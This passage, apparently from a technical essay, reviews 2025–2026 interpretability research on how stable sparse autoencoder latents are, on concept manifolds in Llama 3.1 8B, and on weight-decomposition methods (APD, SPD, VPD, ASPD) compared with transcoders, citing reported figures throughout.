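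Latents are even less stable across seeds when autoencoders are trained on text unfamiliar to the model. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on text the models had generated. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% of latents agreed across seeds, compared with 13% when the training text was one set of instruction data. But for five other models, ordinary web text gave about the same agreement or better, so matching the text more closely to the model did not make the latents stable.

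More training data helps sparse autoencoders learn more consistent latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the latents would change little with more data. Even perfect agreement between autoencoders would not show that later layers use the latents.

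*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of the instability. The latents that don't recur across runs have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together they span subspaces that do recur, so different runs seem to find the same structure and divide it differently. This fits the milder version of the middle view in the comment thread.

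The most influential latents can be less likely than others to recur in another training run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in the middle layers of ten models, a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. The researchers ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. These autoencoders limit how many latents are active but not how large they are, so they can build the dominant direction from many different groups of latents whose other components cancel out. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so an ablation test can favour latents that arose by chance in one training run.

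This is strong evidence that the statistics of activations shape latents. It is closest to the second example, in which an autoencoder divides up something the network uses, but not necessarily in the way the network does. But the remedy required no information from later layers. The researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which raised the share of top latents that recurred in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Autoencoders with the older penalty on the size of latents hardly had the problem.

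### Curves in a language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested part of the second example on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers, many of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote sentences that differed mainly in one variable, such as a temperature, a year or a colour. At layer 19, the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens and measured how many latents each needed to rebuild these shapes.

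An autoencoder can represent a curve with a small, fixed group of latents that act as coordinates for the whole shape, or it can give each stretch of the curve its own latent, as Michaud and colleagues had found on artificial circles. On Llama, the autoencoders did something in between, using many partly redundant latents that covered overlapping stretches of different sizes. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. Rebuilding a shape took far more latents than the dimensions it occupied. Among the latents that represented years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature curve with a latent for cold weather at one end and one for extreme heat at the other.

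These results support the claim that a researcher who reads latents one at a time could easily miss the curve. However, Bhalla and colleagues partly recovered the curves by grouping latents that tended to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the shapes for temperature and colour, and revealed a previously unknown one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to several things. Still, it used only one layer's activations, so finding hidden curves does not always require looking at later layers.

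There is less evidence for the second example's other claim, that the network divides the curve differently from the autoencoder. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one typical point to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They conclude that the curves influence the model's behaviour. But moving along the spiral in the first example would also change the output smoothly, so this result doesn't show whether later layers use the curve itself or only read a few straight directions that cross it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the autoencoder's segments with the distinctions that later layers make, which Bhalla and colleagues did not do.

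## Decomposing weights instead of activations, 2025 to 2026

A network's weights contain its whole function, while its activations also reflect the data passing through it. In the three-neuron network that computes a square, the output weights (1, 2, 2) form a rank-one matrix, so the output depends on only one direction of the activation space. Moving the activations along (2, −1, 0), for instance, does not change the output. A decomposition of the weights should give such directions no component, because the network does not use them.

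Where many circuits overlap, reading the matrix is not enough, so researchers need a way to divide the weights into parts. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form a single vector in the space of all weights. Changing the weights along that vector should alter the output only when the network uses the fact.

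### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), writes the full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum of parameter components:

$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$$

The method trains the components with three losses. The first penalises any difference between their sum and the original weights. The second trains the components so that a few are enough for each input. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then penalises any difference between the network's original output and its output using only the highest-ranked components, on average $k$ per input. The third favours components whose matrices have low rank, so that each reads from and writes to few directions.

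Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models. One of them squeezes five inputs through two dimensions, or 40 inputs through ten, and rebuilds them:

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each input uses one column of $W$, so the right components are the columns. APD found the columns' directions almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99, but its versions were about 7 to 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, cannot return more components than the matrix's smaller dimension, so it would have found at most two or ten components, depending on the model.

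Another model computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Turning off half the components usually changed the output little if those for the active inputs stayed on, although some components also contained part of a second function. The last toy model splits the 50 neurons across two layers. APD's components covered both layers, as intended, but more of them mixed two functions.

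APD's success on the compressed computation model may be little evidence that it can separate circuits in superposition. Computation in superposition works only if few inputs are active at once, and Braun and colleagues suspected that their model depended on this less than it should. Their experiments did not settle the question, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead.

APD was also impractical for real models. Every component is as large as the network, so APD's memory use could grow with the square of the number of weights. Apollo Research acknowledged when posting the results that getting them had required a lot of tuning, and suspected that choosing a fixed number of components had caused the mixing.

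### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed most of this cost. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents that work together can later form a larger parameter component.

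SPD also replaces the fixed number of active components with a causal importance, $g_c$, between 0 and 1. Small networks trained alongside the subcomponents predict it for each input. During training, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, and one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The masked network must still match the original network's output. A further loss pushes all importances towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high importance only if removing it would change the output.

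The squaring network shows why testing with all the unimportant parts off is not enough. Its output weights (1, 2, 2) are also the sum of (1, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0), (0, 0, 9) and a remainder, (0, −2, −7). Used alone, (1, 0, 0) gives the correct output at $x = 1$, (0, 4, 0) at $x = 2$ and (0, 0, 9) at $x = 3$. This decomposition needs only one part per input, but it is a lookup table unrelated to how the layer computes squares. Random masks reveal the problem because they can leave unimportant parts partly on. At $x = 2$, leaving (1, 0, 0) half on changes the output from 4 to 5.

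SPD recovered the columns of the first toy model with almost no shortening. It also worked on models where APD had failed. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into the toy model, SPD used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for it. A transcoder with a larger dictionary could have kept splitting the same simple map into narrower latents. SPD also handled compressed computation across three layers, where APD had been too sensitive to its settings.

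SPD also corrected an APD result. APD had divided the output matrix of the compressed computation model into 100 components, roughly one for each function, but SPD found a single rank-50 component that the network used as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD had been wrong because of a poor choice of $k$. The wrong answer had looked reasonable, and the researchers had not been sure in advance which answer was right, even though they had built the model. SPD can make a similar mistake if the penalty on importance is too strong.

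Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to language models. Because a word's importance can depend on the words around it, they gave the networks that predict importance access to other positions in the text. In a small transformer trained to find an earlier marker and copy the token after it, SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. They also decomposed GPT2-small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing a single direction in the first layer made "golf" much less likely after Woods's name, but the model could still name Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. Decomposing with so little text can write new computations into weights that the two sentences do not use, a risk Christensen and Smith tried to limit.

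### Worst-case masks and a whole language model

Much of the same team, by then at Goodfire, decomposed a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026). Their method is adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use. It keeps the random masks and adds masks chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible within the limits set by the importances. The added masks matter when, for example, two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions. Removing both may do no harm, but removing only one does, so both should count as important.

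Two mechanisms that the network uses on different inputs can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, so limiting subcomponents to rank one does not always separate them. VPD therefore adds an extra penalty for using a subcomponent. The penalty per use grows with how often the network needs the subcomponent, which favors splitting such mechanisms into separate subcomponents. Even so, some subcomponents still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the value they read was positive or negative.

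The target was a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed all of its weight matrices except those that convert tokens to activations and back. Training began with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 had some importance at each token. How well these reproduce the model depends on how much of the rest stays on:

| Subcomponents in the test | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
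|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last two rows are the fairest measure of a short explanation because they exclude everything the method classifies as unimportant. Their values are close to the one-tenth that OpenAI's sparse autoencoder recovered on GPT-4. VPD replaced nearly the whole network and the autoencoder replaced only one layer, but the comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size and training.

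The decomposition is much less robust than its principle requires. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful mask, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents strongly affect the output. Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because in a network with many circuits in superposition, a thorough search could combine the faint noise from inactive circuits to change the output. The researchers do not know how much robustness is enough, but think considerably more is possible.

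### Comparisons with transcoders

The closest alternative to parameter decomposition is a transcoder, which replaces the layer with a wider one. The replacement may work differently from the original layer, whereas parameter components are parts of the original weights. Braun and colleagues noted in 2025 that a transcoder with a finite dictionary always leaves some error. A transcoder's latents can also split more freely than components that must sum to the weights.

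*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tested this by replacing all four of the model's MLP layers (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) at once. At equal sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than ordinary transcoders did, whether the researchers counted active parts per matrix, per layer or by number of parameters. The test favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train on each layer's output. With matched training objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. VPD still held up better than the transcoders when the researchers evaluated them on an objective other than the one used in training.

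To test interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activated the same latent or subcomponent, plus one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

The clearest difference was in splitting. The researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. In every case, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens, with similar sparsity and reconstruction. Transcoders used nearly all their latents whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that VPD's decomposition does not depend on dictionary size the way the results of activation-based methods often do, but it does not prove that the decomposition is correct.

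VPD also works on attention layers, which have been hard to decompose with transcoders. In the model's second attention layer, one pair of subcomponents made several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this behaviour in all of them, so a researcher studying one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism.

### One circuit and one edit

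Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction and kept 150. The two strongest paths are easy to follow. One carries gender information from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer. Removing a subcomponent at the end of this path changes the top prediction to "his". The other path responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

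Without worst-case masks, the same search kept only six subcomponents, nearly all on these two paths. With these six alone, the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the original, but under worst-case masks the probability falls below 0.0005 because the six do nothing to suppress other predictions. The circuit therefore looks like a complete explanation only when it is tested without such masks. The researchers warn that much earlier work on circuits probably has this flaw, since it did not use these masks either. The larger circuit is also incomplete. Its probability for "her" falls to 0.443 under worst-case masks, and the researchers did not work out what most of its 150 subcomponents do.

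They also edited the model by hand. They took a subcomponent that becomes active on the first character of an emoticon and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, small low-rank changes to the same matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the hand edit near the emoticons but more in other text. With 947, it caused less in both. The researchers say they chose an unusually easy case, so the result shows little more than that a subcomponent can be used to edit the model's behaviour.

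Their graphs show how strongly subcomponents influence each other on a given text, but not the functions that turn one into the next, so nobody could run the graph without the original model. The method also has no general measure of how simple a component is. It relies on low rank and rare use as stand-ins, and the researchers have no reason to think these are the best ones.

### Weights still need data

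A commenter under the January essay raised a more basic objection. Someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B could not tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be safe for one task and dangerous for another. The commenter added that it is hard to discover, by studying a model's internals, that the model lacks a concept or value it ought to have.

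The objection is right about weights in isolation, but all of these methods also use data. They run the network on data to decide which components matter, and researchers label the components by reading the texts on which the network uses them, so the meaning comes from the data. If no text in the dataset triggers some harmful behaviour, nothing in training rewards the method for isolating the weights behind it. Decomposing weights therefore still depends on data, which was Chughtai and Bushnaq's criticism of sparse autoencoders, but the dependence is different because patterns in the data count only if they affect which weights the network needs.

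### Tying weights to activation features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that weight decomposition should make more use of activations. A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts in many ways, and the matrix alone does not show which parts the model uses as units. VPD identifies these parts mainly from the model's final output, but in a deep model that signal has to pass back through many layers.

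Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), trains a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together. Each latent $c$ stands for a feature of nearby activations and also switches one weight component on or off. If $x$ is the matrix's input, the components rebuild its output as

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

where $g_c$ is 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. One loss compares $\hat y$ with the true output $y = Wx$, and another measures how well the latents rebuild the activations. About 32 components are active per token.

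Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models, using an intruder test in which chance is 0.20:

| Method | GPT2-small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importance below 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

With low importances ignored, VPD matches the transcoder on GPT2-small but stays close to chance on the two larger models. Keeping this threshold and adding a loss on the matrix's own output raised VPD's scores there to 0.38 and 0.34, which supports the claim that VPD lacks a strong enough local signal in deep models. Better tuning might also help, since Cao and colleagues used the same main loss weights for VPD on all three models. Still, these results seriously weaken the hope that VPD will scale without major changes.

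They also deleted the components that most affected a chosen latent of a separately trained sparse autoencoder. On Qwen-3-8B, the effects of ASPD's deletions were 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen latent as those of random deletions, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD. Even with ASPD, only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen latent. The test also assumes the autoencoder's latents are the right targets, which the January essay disputes, so it may favour a method that itself learns an activation dictionary.

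Cao and colleagues treat a transcoder for a single matrix as a special case of their method, ASPD. The transcoder drops the loss for rebuilding activations and uses the same direction, $v_c$, both to decide whether a component is active and to read its input. They conclude that a transcoder is a form of parameter decomposition. That holds only under a looser definition than the one used for APD, SPD and VPD, because neither ASPD nor the transcoder requires its components to sum to the original weights.

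ASPD also leaves out the tests that remove components in random or worst-case combinations and check the whole network's output. Without them, training gives ASPD no information about what later layers use. In the essay's adding network, for example, ASPD could reproduce the first layer's output well but, like a transcoder, give each stretch of the unused spiral its own latent and weight component. High intruder scores would not rule out this mistake, since the latents of random networks can also get readable labels.

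Cao and colleagues tried adding these tests, but only to the transcoder and only with random masks. The transcoder's intruder score on Qwen-3-8B fell from 0.60 to 0.22. They still think the tests are valuable, because the tests discourage splitting and should let components be edited independently. Adapting the tests to ASPD would take considerable work, which they leave for later.
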